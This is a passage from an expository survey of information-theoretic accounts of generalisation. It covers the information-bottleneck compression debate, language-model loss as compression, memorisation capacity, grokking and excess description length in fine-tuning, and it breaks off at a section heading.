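The bound fails because it multiplies the information by the largest possible loss difference, and the typical difference is far smaller. Scaling by the typical difference gives the right order, but then the information doesn't improve the bound. In the same experiments, the root-mean-square loss difference alone was a valid bound only 12–13% above the gap. Adding noise as large as the whole range of the loss differences also works, with a bound at most 1.44 times the gap, but again a calculation without information theory gives the same order.

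Yueksel compares two learners to show that the number of bits in the weights can be a poor guide to generalisation. One returns the sample average, and the other returns that average stretched by a factor that depends on its length. Each vector determines the other, so the two learners hold exactly the same information about the sample. With a million examples of fair coins, the stretched version has a generalisation gap about 100 times as large, though both gaps are tiny. If noise of size 0.0001 is added to the loss differences, the first learner's differences carry at most 300 bits about the training set, and the second's carry at least 125,000.

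Mutual information measures how well an observer can distinguish training samples by looking at the weights, regardless of how far the weights move. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, propose the Wasserstein distance instead, which depends on distances between weight vectors. Gradient descent generalises because each example moves the weights only slightly, but a slight movement can still be enough to identify the example with certainty. Low mutual information is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small generalisation gap.

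## A deep classifier on the information plane: the compression dispute

Gradient descent can generalise well even when the weights it learns reveal the training set. Some researchers have therefore tried to explain generalisation instead by the information that a network's layers keep about each input. If a network with fixed weights receives a random input X with label Y, and T is the outputs of all the neurons in one hidden layer, then I(X;T) measures how well T identifies the input and I(T;Y) measures how well T identifies the label. The idea is that a layer that discards everything irrelevant to the label cannot depend on accidental details of the training examples.

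### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to summarise a signal without losing what matters about it. A transcript of speech has far less entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. Older theories of lossy compression need a rule that says how bad each error is. Tishby and colleagues replace the rule with a second variable, such as the transcript or a label, and look for the summary T that minimises

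I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. The best summary satisfies

p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z] · exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the relative entropy D is in nats. An input x is therefore likely to go to a summary t that predicts nearly the same labels as x itself. The right side depends on the assignments being solved for, so an algorithm starts from a guess and recalculates until the values settle.

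For example, let the input be two fair coin tosses, and let the label copy the first toss, except that noise flips it 10% of the time. The input has 2 bits of entropy but only 0.531 bits of information about the label. The best T ignores the second toss and keeps a blurred copy of the first. If the copy is wrong with probability q, it disagrees with the label with probability r = 0.1 + 0.8q, and the equation becomes

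ln[(1−q)/q] = 0.8β ln[(1−r)/r].

| β | Chance that the copy is wrong | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.56 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.696 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.998 | 0.531 |

When β is below 1.56, the best T keeps no information about the input. As β rises above 1.56, it quickly approaches an exact copy of the first toss. A layer that copied both tosses would hold 2 bits about the input but still only 0.531 bits about the label.

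A plot of I(T;Y) against I(X;T) is called the information plane, and the best summaries form a curve that no layer can lie above. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed placing a neural network's layers on this plane in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015). Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so by the data-processing inequality neither quantity can increase from one layer to the next.

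### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked the layers of a small network on the information plane during training. Its inputs were the 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. An almost noiseless rule split the patterns into two classes of about equal size, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information on the label. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The hidden neurons used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

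To estimate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They then counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and label. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights, each trained on a random 85% of the patterns.

In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the fitting phase. Over thousands more epochs, I(X;T) fell while the information about the label mostly kept rising, which they called the compression phase. The 50 networks took similar paths and ended close to the theoretical curve.

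Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Early in training the batches agree on the direction of the step. Later the differences between batches are much larger than the average gradient, and the weights wander at random among values that keep the training error low. They argued that this wandering maximises the remaining uncertainty about the input given the layer, which is the same as minimising I(X;T). They believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning, but said that the results needed checking on larger problems. They also used compression to explain why depth helps. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer had not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six had learned it within 400.

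One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results counted against a simple link between compression and generalisation. Networks trained on only 5% of the patterns also compressed, but lost information about the label in the process. The two researchers described this as overfitting caused largely by the compression phase.

### Other activation functions and full-batch training

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the compression phase (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common activation function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. I(X;T) rose throughout training in the ReLU layers, and the network still generalised well. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks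 trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different estimator of I(X;T).

A single neuron shows why. Suppose X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron's output, tanh(wX), is sorted into 30 bins. The bin carries 2.6 bits about X at w = 0.1 and 4.9 bits at w = 1, where the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins. At w = 10 most outputs are close to −1 or 1, and the bin carries 2.0 bits. At w = 100 it carries 1.1 bits, little more than the sign of X. Because weights tend to grow during training, the estimate first rises and then falls, even without random wandering. With ReLU, half the inputs produce zero, but the outputs for the other half spread out further as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

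Saxe and colleagues tested the role of randomness by training networks on the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from sampling batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change from consistent to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress.

They also found a flaw in the theoretical argument. The random wandering of the weights maximises their entropy over many possible training runs. But I(X;T) concerns the inputs to one network with one set of weights, and there is no general reason why that network should lose information about its inputs.

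Compression did not predict generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns overfitted modestly while compressing substantially. In linear networks, whose neurons have no activation function, Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. These networks never compressed in the main experiments, yet some generalised well and others badly.

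### What the bins measured

The largest problem with the original plots is that the quantity on their horizontal axis, I(X;T), does not change during training. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that when inputs vary continuously and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The layer's outputs have unlimited precision, so they can preserve infinitely many digits of the input even if the layer has few neurons.

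With a finite set of inputs, I(X;T) is finite but constant. Two different patterns give a tanh neuron exactly the same output only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which random weights almost never do. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, every layer therefore gave each pattern a different output and held exactly 12 bits about the input throughout training. ReLU is an exception because it can send many inputs to exactly zero, but the information then changes only in jumps, when inputs start or stop sharing an output.

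Amjad and Geiger conclude that an estimate of an infinite quantity reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network. Binning discards digits that the network still uses, so Saxe and colleagues point out that the choice of bins, or of a noise level, is arbitrary. In a linear network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the first layer's outputs now spread over ten times as many bins of the same width. Two networks that generalise equally well can therefore have very different estimates of I(X;T).

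Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, identify a separate problem, which remains even if I(X;T) is finite. Without noise in the coin example, the label always equals the first toss. T can never hold more information about the label than about the input, so an exact copy of the label is the best summary for every β above 1, and the gradual trade-off in the table disappears. Summaries that copy the label some of the time and are blank otherwise are also on the optimal curve, although they are uninteresting as representations.

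This covers most practical classification, because each training input usually has just one label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the layers of an accurate classifier can then differ in how much they compress but not in how well they predict. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for two equally common classes. If its last layer outputs the memorised label, that layer holds 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, which is the optimum. A network that has learned a real rule can reach the same point, so optimality on the training set is little evidence that a network has learned one.

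Mutual information also does not measure how hard a representation is to use. Amjad and Geiger compare a layer that puts the two classes at opposite ends of a line with one that alternates them along it. Both can hold the same number of bits about the input and the label, but a single threshold separates the classes only in the first. V-information, which depends on what a limited predictor can compute, would distinguish the two layers.

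### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the information meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron's output, in training and in use. The noise destroys the finest digits of each output, so I(X;T) becomes finite and depends on the weights. A network trained on MNIST made 51 errors on the validation images with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 50 without noise.

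They explain compression with one tanh neuron and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. Early in training the four outputs move apart, and once the gaps between them exceed the noise, the neuron holds nearly 2 bits about the input. As the weight grows, tanh pushes the outputs for −3 and −1 so close together that the noise hides the difference, which leaves about 1.5 bits. When the output for 1 merges with them, 0.81 bits remain, just enough to identify the class. With larger noise the first three outputs never become distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes move apart and never falls.

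Goldfeld and colleagues also found, in the network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, that I(X;T) fell when inputs of the same class clustered together in a layer and rose when they spread out. Clustering does not require tanh, since it also occurred in a linear version of the network and in a small example with a variant of ReLU. Networks without noise formed clusters too. The binned estimates in earlier experiments had tracked this clustering, not a loss of mutual information. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened out at the full 12 bits.

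They also tested whether the clustering helps. A penalty that kept the weight vectors close to perpendicular and of length 1 stopped the neurons from saturating, and compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. In the compressing network, the loss on test data began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two layers were still compressing. The network was at least as accurate without compression on this one small task, though a difference of one percentage point does not show that compression is harmful.

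Information is harder to measure in larger networks because the number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For the small network, a theoretical guarantee that the error stayed within a tenth of the plot's height would have taken 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result. In a convolutional network for MNIST, even two bins per neuron kept nearly all of the 13.3 bits needed to identify one of 10,000 images, so the estimate for a whole layer showed no compression at any point. Estimates for individual neurons and the distances between images of the same class did show clustering.

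### The replies and an exact calculation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to Saxe and colleagues' 2018 paper during its public review. They said that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, *Information Bottleneck*, 2022). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues tested the disputed ReLU example with a new estimator and found both phases.

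Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks whose neurons could output only 256 different values. The rounding was part of the network, so its layers really did lose information, and a direct count gave the exact amount. They used the original task, with the following results:

| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Compression | Compression |
| Last hidden layer | Compression | No compression |
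| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant information | No or very little compression |

Binning alone therefore did not create the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw in the last hidden layer, but Saxe and colleagues were right about ReLU. Lorenzen and colleagues also found that a rounded layer rarely loses much information. Three neurons with 256 values each have about 17 million possible states, far more than the 4,096 inputs. On MNIST, they saw small compression phases in ReLU layers only when the network had a two-neuron bottleneck, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but nearly all their layers kept the maximum information throughout training, so the exact calculation was least informative for the most accurate networks.

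Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still describes a fast fitting phase and a slow compression phase, and argues that the compression phase lets gradient descent reach the theoretical optimum. The thesis includes a study with Alemi of infinitely wide networks, where many information quantities have exact formulas. It reports that compressing the input contributed to generalisation in these models. Lorenzen and colleagues count the same study among those that found no compression phase. Their tally, based on a 2020 review by Geiger, lists six studies that observed the phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results.

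Recent papers do not agree on how common compression is. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the evidence as inconsistent and attributes this to the difficulty of estimation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, that found both phases during training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that ReLU networks generalise without a compression phase under the standard measure. It proposes a measure based on synergy, the predictive power that inputs have only in combination, and reports clear compression phases across many networks under that measure. The new measure may describe training better, but it does not support the original claim, which concerned I(X;T).

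### Compression that the task requires

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that networks lose information about inputs they have to ignore. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 that determined the answer and 70 that were pure noise. The hidden layer's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no compression phase. The network discarded the irrelevant information while fitting the relevant part, not in a separate phase afterwards. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Gabrié and colleagues likewise found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the task mixes relevant and irrelevant information.

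The claims about the cause and effect of compression have less support. Compression also occurs in full-batch training, where gradients have no sampling noise, so noisy gradients are not a necessary cause. Some networks generalise well without compressing, so generalisation does not require compression. Compression may still help in some networks, but the experiments on the original task give no evidence that it does. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats the training of language models as lossy compression, also notes these objections to the two-phase account.

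The information in a layer is related to the information in the weights if we measure the layer on the training inputs, because the weights that turn those inputs into T also depend on them. By the chain rule, the information that the weights and the layer's activity together hold about the sample equals the information in the weights plus whatever the activity adds. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this connection between compressing representations and compressing weights. For a network fixed in advance, I(X;T) does not measure how much the network has memorised.

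Engineers can also make compression part of the training objective. In the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, the network outputs a probability distribution and samples T from it. Training adds a penalty equal to the relative entropy of that distribution from a fixed reference distribution. Averaged over inputs, this penalty is at least I(X;T), so keeping it small limits how much information about the input the layer can hold. Amjad and Geiger note that such methods classify remarkably well, but attribute their success to the added randomness and the substitute objective rather than to the bottleneck principle.

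## A language model in pretraining: what the weights store

Information in a network's layers was hard to measure because the result depended on the bins or noise that researchers chose. Researchers can measure the information in a language model's weights more directly, because the training loss is a code length. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text.

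### Next-token prediction as compression

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the average code length of the tokens that did come next. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurred, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on to the end of the text. If three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last interval is 1/64 wide. Specifying a number inside it takes 6 bits, the sum of the three code lengths (1, 2 and 3 bits), plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole text. A decoder with the same model uses this number to repeat the divisions and recover the tokens.

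*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks the loss of small models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The perplexity of one with 160 million weights fell from about 63,000 to about 50 on text outside its training set. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so the loss fell from 15.9 to 5.6.

Saving ten bits on each of the 300 billion training tokens adds up to 3 trillion bits, over 1,000 times what the model's 160 million 16-bit weights can hold, so the saving does not measure how much the weights store. Most of the saving must come from regularities such as grammar, which the weights store once and apply to millions of tokens.

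Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models to compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. All the models are transformers, the network design behind most language models. Here are the results as a percentage of the original size:

| Compressor | Compressed text | Text plus weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
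| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model needed only 0.66 bits per byte, though part of this may be recall, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Decompressing the file also requires the model, whose weights take up 140 times as much space as the original text. With the weights counted, the model would save space over LZMA2, a standard compressor, only after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the best model size for compression depends on how much data there is to compress.

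The sender can avoid transmitting the weights by training during compression. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network and update it identically after each piece of text, so they need to share only the training program and the compressed text. The total code length then includes the extra bits needed while the network is still learning, as it did for the learner who predicted each coin flip before seeing it. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), one of the two leading methods on the Large Text Compression Benchmark works this way.

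Other researchers have used compression to compare models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) argues that a model's ability rises linearly with how well it compresses text outside its training data, and *Information Capacity* (2025) rates open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. Neither method measures how much information the weights store about the training data.

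### Storage measured with random tokens

To measure that, Morris and colleagues removed the regularities. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence had 64 × 11 = 704 bits of entropy. Knowing how the tokens were drawn does not help compress a sequence. If a trained model encodes its training sequences in 500 bits each on average, the weights must hold at least the other 204 bits per sequence, all of them specific to the training sample. The average saving, H(S) minus the code length of S given W, cannot exceed I(W;S).

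The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. They stored small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total stored stopped growing, so the models stored fewer bits per sequence as more sequences were added. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Across all sizes, storage capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. Morris and colleagues give a general estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. In one small model, this estimate predicted the total stored with an average error below 2% when they changed the sequence length or the vocabulary.

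The figure is a lower bound on how much the weights could store, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Morris and colleagues expected storage on their largest datasets to keep rising with more training.

### Storage measured with facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured something closer to knowledge in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together carry about 47 bits per person. They trained models on biographies of these people, with varied wording, and calculated the fewest bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy.

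The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were filler and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of each useful passage limited the drop to a factor of 2.

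Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tuned training more thoroughly than earlier studies and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. Their facts are random triples of subject, relation and object, and every entity has its own token. They searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could store a whole dataset, and found that the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The parameter count grows much faster than the width, because the network needs a vector for every entity and the number of entities grows in proportion to the number of facts. The slow growth in width therefore does not imply far greater capacity than earlier studies found. The largest test stored 49,920 facts of 14 bits each, about 700,000 bits in total, in a network with about 321,000 parameters, 99% of them in the table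 of entity vectors. That is 2.2 bits per parameter, and the six largest datasets all gave between 2.04 and 2.19, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

These estimates imply that a trained transformer stores a few bits per parameter, well below the 16 or 32 bits each weight occupies. The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits does not show that networks store facts less efficiently than random tokens, because the estimates come from different data, training lengths and formulas.

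Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this limit to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. The year a university was founded, for example, takes about 9 bits to specify among roughly 500 plausible years, and a model has to store it because reasoning can't recover it. Li asked 93 open models of known size 1,400 factual questions and found that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The 90% interval for a size estimate extends a factor of about 3 in either direction. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones answered no more questions correctly than older ones of the same size, although other work finds that general ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that better training can fit skills, but not arbitrary facts, into fewer parameters.

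### When the data no longer fit

When a model trains on ordinary text, its weights can hold information about both the source and the sample. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues trained smaller models on web text without duplicates and compared them with their larger reference model, which was trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a training sequence and the smaller model needs 150, they count 50 bits as memorised. If the smaller model needs more bits than the reference model, they count none.

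The number of memorised bits rose with the size of the training set until the data filled the model's capacity, then fell. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached capacity and fell quickly beyond it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, they completed training sequences no more often than new ones, so their successes came from generalisation.

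Large models can store very little per training token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 29 billion bits, an average of 0.002 bits per token, though a few sequences can take up far more. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised sequences contained other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. An accurate learner sometimes has to memorise such rare examples.

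### Grokking and the speed of memorising

If capacity alone decided the matter, a network with room for all its training labels would memorise them, and only a network without room would have to find a rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on modular division. For a prime p, the answer to a/b is the number c from 0 to p − 1 for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. Small transformers trained on half of all the pairs (a, b), and the other half served as the test. Networks often fit the training pairs long before they can answer the test pairs, and researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. (Morris and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the point at which a full model begins to generalise.)

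Song and Ye first measured storage with random labels and found 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of 3.6. The figure may be low because their networks stored one label per sequence and were trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorising. Capacity therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the network.

Spare capacity did not always lead to memorising. For p = 107, the training labels contain about 38,000 bits. A network with 137,000 parameters could store about 107,000 bits, yet in at least one of ten runs it generalised without delay.

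Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long each network took to fit random labels with the same number of bits, and how long it took to answer unseen division problems. Memorisation time depended mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the labels filled. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data if the labels fill a tenth of capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Both times fall as networks grow, but generalisation time falls less steeply. Small networks therefore generalise before they memorise, while larger ones memorise first.

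Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, which was typically about 32% smaller. The fitted formulas also implied that no size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, as Song and Ye found five exceptions at the primes 173, 181 and 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199. The formulas need new constants for each training setup, and the measured time to generalise may include some time spent memorising.

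A network's capacity limits how much it can memorise, and whether it memorises or generalises first depends on which it can do faster. On web text, models began to generalise only after they had memorised as much as they could. This may be because web text contains no rule that a small network can learn faster than it can store examples.

### A model's text and a child's

Frank compares the number of words that models and children receive. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that a child receives 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and gives 30 to 40 million by age three as an approximate upper limit. *Reading Without a Reader* estimates about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to 1 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model trained on 15 trillion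 tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 11.5 trillion words, over 100,000 times the estimate of 100 million for a 13-year-old.

Models trained on about as many words as a child hears learn some grammar but do poorly in other areas. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words. GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard did acceptably on grammar, but worse on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic data. Frank finds that children learn words faster per word heard as they learn more, whereas models get constant proportional returns.

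The number of bits in a text depends on what the learner already expects, so counting bits instead of words does not settle which learner is more efficient. A hundred million words take up about 600 megabytes. If they compressed as well as Wikipedia does, they would come to 1.6 billion bits with gzip but only 0.4 billion with the largest Chinchilla model.

The prior also affects how many examples a learner needs. A learner that gave the true rule a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can fall up to 1,000 bits behind someone who knew the rule, but one that gave it 1/1,000 can fall at most 10 bits behind. The learner with the better prior may need far fewer examples, even though it makes no better use of each one.

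In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) lists three possible reasons for the gap: children's existing conceptual knowledge, their use of other senses, and the social, interactive nature of their input. Existing knowledge gives children a better prior. Sight and touch supply bits that a word count leaves out. Interaction can work like binary search, where each question depends on the last answer, so each example provides more information. Counting words does not separate these effects.

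### Where a prior comes from

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that experience alone cannot supply the first prior. As in the hidden-rule case, a learner that gives every rule equal probability never does better than chance on unseen inputs. Practice on earlier problems does not help if the learner also treats every series of problems as equally likely, because predicting the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem.

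Natural selection can improve predictions on new inputs only if the initial population already favoured some functions over others. Imagine a population of creatures in which every function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs is equally common. Each day brings a new input, and only creatures with the right output survive. After three days, all the survivors handle the three tested inputs correctly, but only 1 in 19 of them survives the fourth day.

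Ebtekar and colleagues propose using Solomonoff induction, a bias towards short programs. The learner mixes the predictions of all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they let programs consult everything the learner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point, q. A short program can then fetch a long one from q.

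They compare this learner with any rival predictor, whose code is p. On any data x, the learner's total code length exceeds the rival's by at most

MI_q(p : x) + a constant,

where MI_q(p : x) is the number of bits about x that the rival's code contains and q does not. The proof has two steps. A universal learner with access to p can run the rival's code, so it predicts at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Its advantage over a learner with q alone is then at most the information about x that p adds to q.

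For example, a rival that correctly predicts the next 100 coin flips with certainty beats the learner by 100 bits, and its code must contain about 100 bits about those flips. If a rival's code includes a million random bits unrelated to the data, it gains almost nothing from them. An older bound, based on the length of the rival's code, would allow it an advantage of a million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, a counterpart of the data-processing inequality.

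The theorem does not account for computing time, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. A learner with unlimited resources could commit to a universal prior at the start, but one with limited resources cannot consider every program and keeps finding new candidates as it searches. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the limited learner's bias must accumulate over time. Their argument for this is informal and not part of the theorem, and they describe the evidence that neural networks approximate universal induction as preliminary.

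On this account, a newborn starts with information accumulated by evolution, and an untrained network starts with what its engineers built into its design. If a child predicts speech better than an ideal learner would from the network's starting point, then, apart from the constant, the child's advantage must come from information about speech that the network lacked. A real network also falls short of the ideal learner, so part of the gap between child and model may come from the network's poor use of the text.

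Pretraining is one way to accumulate a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues note that q can include a trained model's weights, so a pretrained model already has much of the relevant information when it begins its next task. For that task, what the model learned from trillions of pretraining tokens is part of the prior, much as a child's prior includes what evolution supplied before birth.

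## A fine-tuned language model: teaching a skill or eliciting one

After pretraining, engineers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The most natural explanation, it argues, is that the pretrained weights already contained the ability to reason, in which case the examples elicited a skill instead of teaching one.

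Test scores alone cannot distinguish teaching a skill from eliciting one, because a model that has a skill but doesn't use it can start with the same score as a model that lacks it. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous skill that is already present, but teaching a missing one takes more of both. Donoway and colleagues propose telling the cases apart with excess description length (EDL), which measures how many bits a model absorbs from its training labels.

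### Sending the labels

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it. Bob has the original model, the training program and the training inputs, but not the labels. Sending the trained weights could take billions of bits, so Alice sends the labels instead, using the same scheme that compresses text while a network trains on it. She encodes each label using the current model's probabilities, and both train on that example. After the last example, Bob can run any further passes through the data on his own, and he ends up with Alice's model.

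Some of those bits would be necessary even with the finished model, because it still cannot predict every label perfectly. EDL subtracts them:

EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the code length of the i-th label just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average code length per label on new examples from the same source.

In a simple example, a model trains on three multiple-choice questions, one at a time, with four options each. It starts by guessing, so it gives the first correct answer a probability of 1/4. After training on that question, it gives the second correct answer a probability of 1/2, and after training on the second, it gives the third 4/5. Encoding the three labels takes 2, 1 and 0.32 bits, or 3.32 in total. If the final model needs 0.25 bits per new question, three questions would take 0.75 bits, so the EDL is 3.32 − 0.75 = 2.57 bits.

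Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 such questions, and both start at 2 bits per label and end at 0.25. The first reaches its final loss after one example, so its EDL is 1.75 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples and has an EDL of about 875 bits. The two models would have the same score before training and the same score after it, but the first apparently only had to be shown which task to do, while the second had to learn the task gradually.

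The coin-guesser's cumulative excess loss was a similar sum, but it compared the learner with someone who knew the source, while EDL compares the learner with its own final state. After 100 flips the coin-guesser has gained 2.74 bits about the bias, but its EDL is only about 2.0 bits because its final predictions are still slightly off. A model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero, however much there was to learn.

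### When the count misleads

Averaged over samples, EDL equals the sum over all examples of how much higher the model's expected loss on new data was when it reached that example than at the end of training. This sum cannot be negative if no update raises that loss on average. Large learning rates or training for too long can break this condition. If the model in the three-question example went on to overfit until it needed 1.5 bits per new question, its EDL would be 3.32 − 3 × 1.5 = −1.18 bits, although it would still predict better than it did at the start. A single measurement can also be negative by chance, especially with a small test set.

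EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the data. If the model trained on all three questions in one batch, each label would take 2 bits to encode, and the EDL would be 5.25 bits even if the final model were equally good. A learning rate that is too low has a similar effect, since the early labels take more bits to encode but the final model doesn't necessarily change. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. But two identical final models can have different EDLs, so EDL can't measure what the weights contain. Comparing EDL between tasks makes sense only if the training procedure is the same.

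By Donoway and colleagues' own formula, EDL per example is a lower limit on how much training lowers the loss, although they describe it as an upper limit. The quick learner above has an EDL of 0.00175 bits per example, but its loss fell by 1.75 bits.

### Four toy cases

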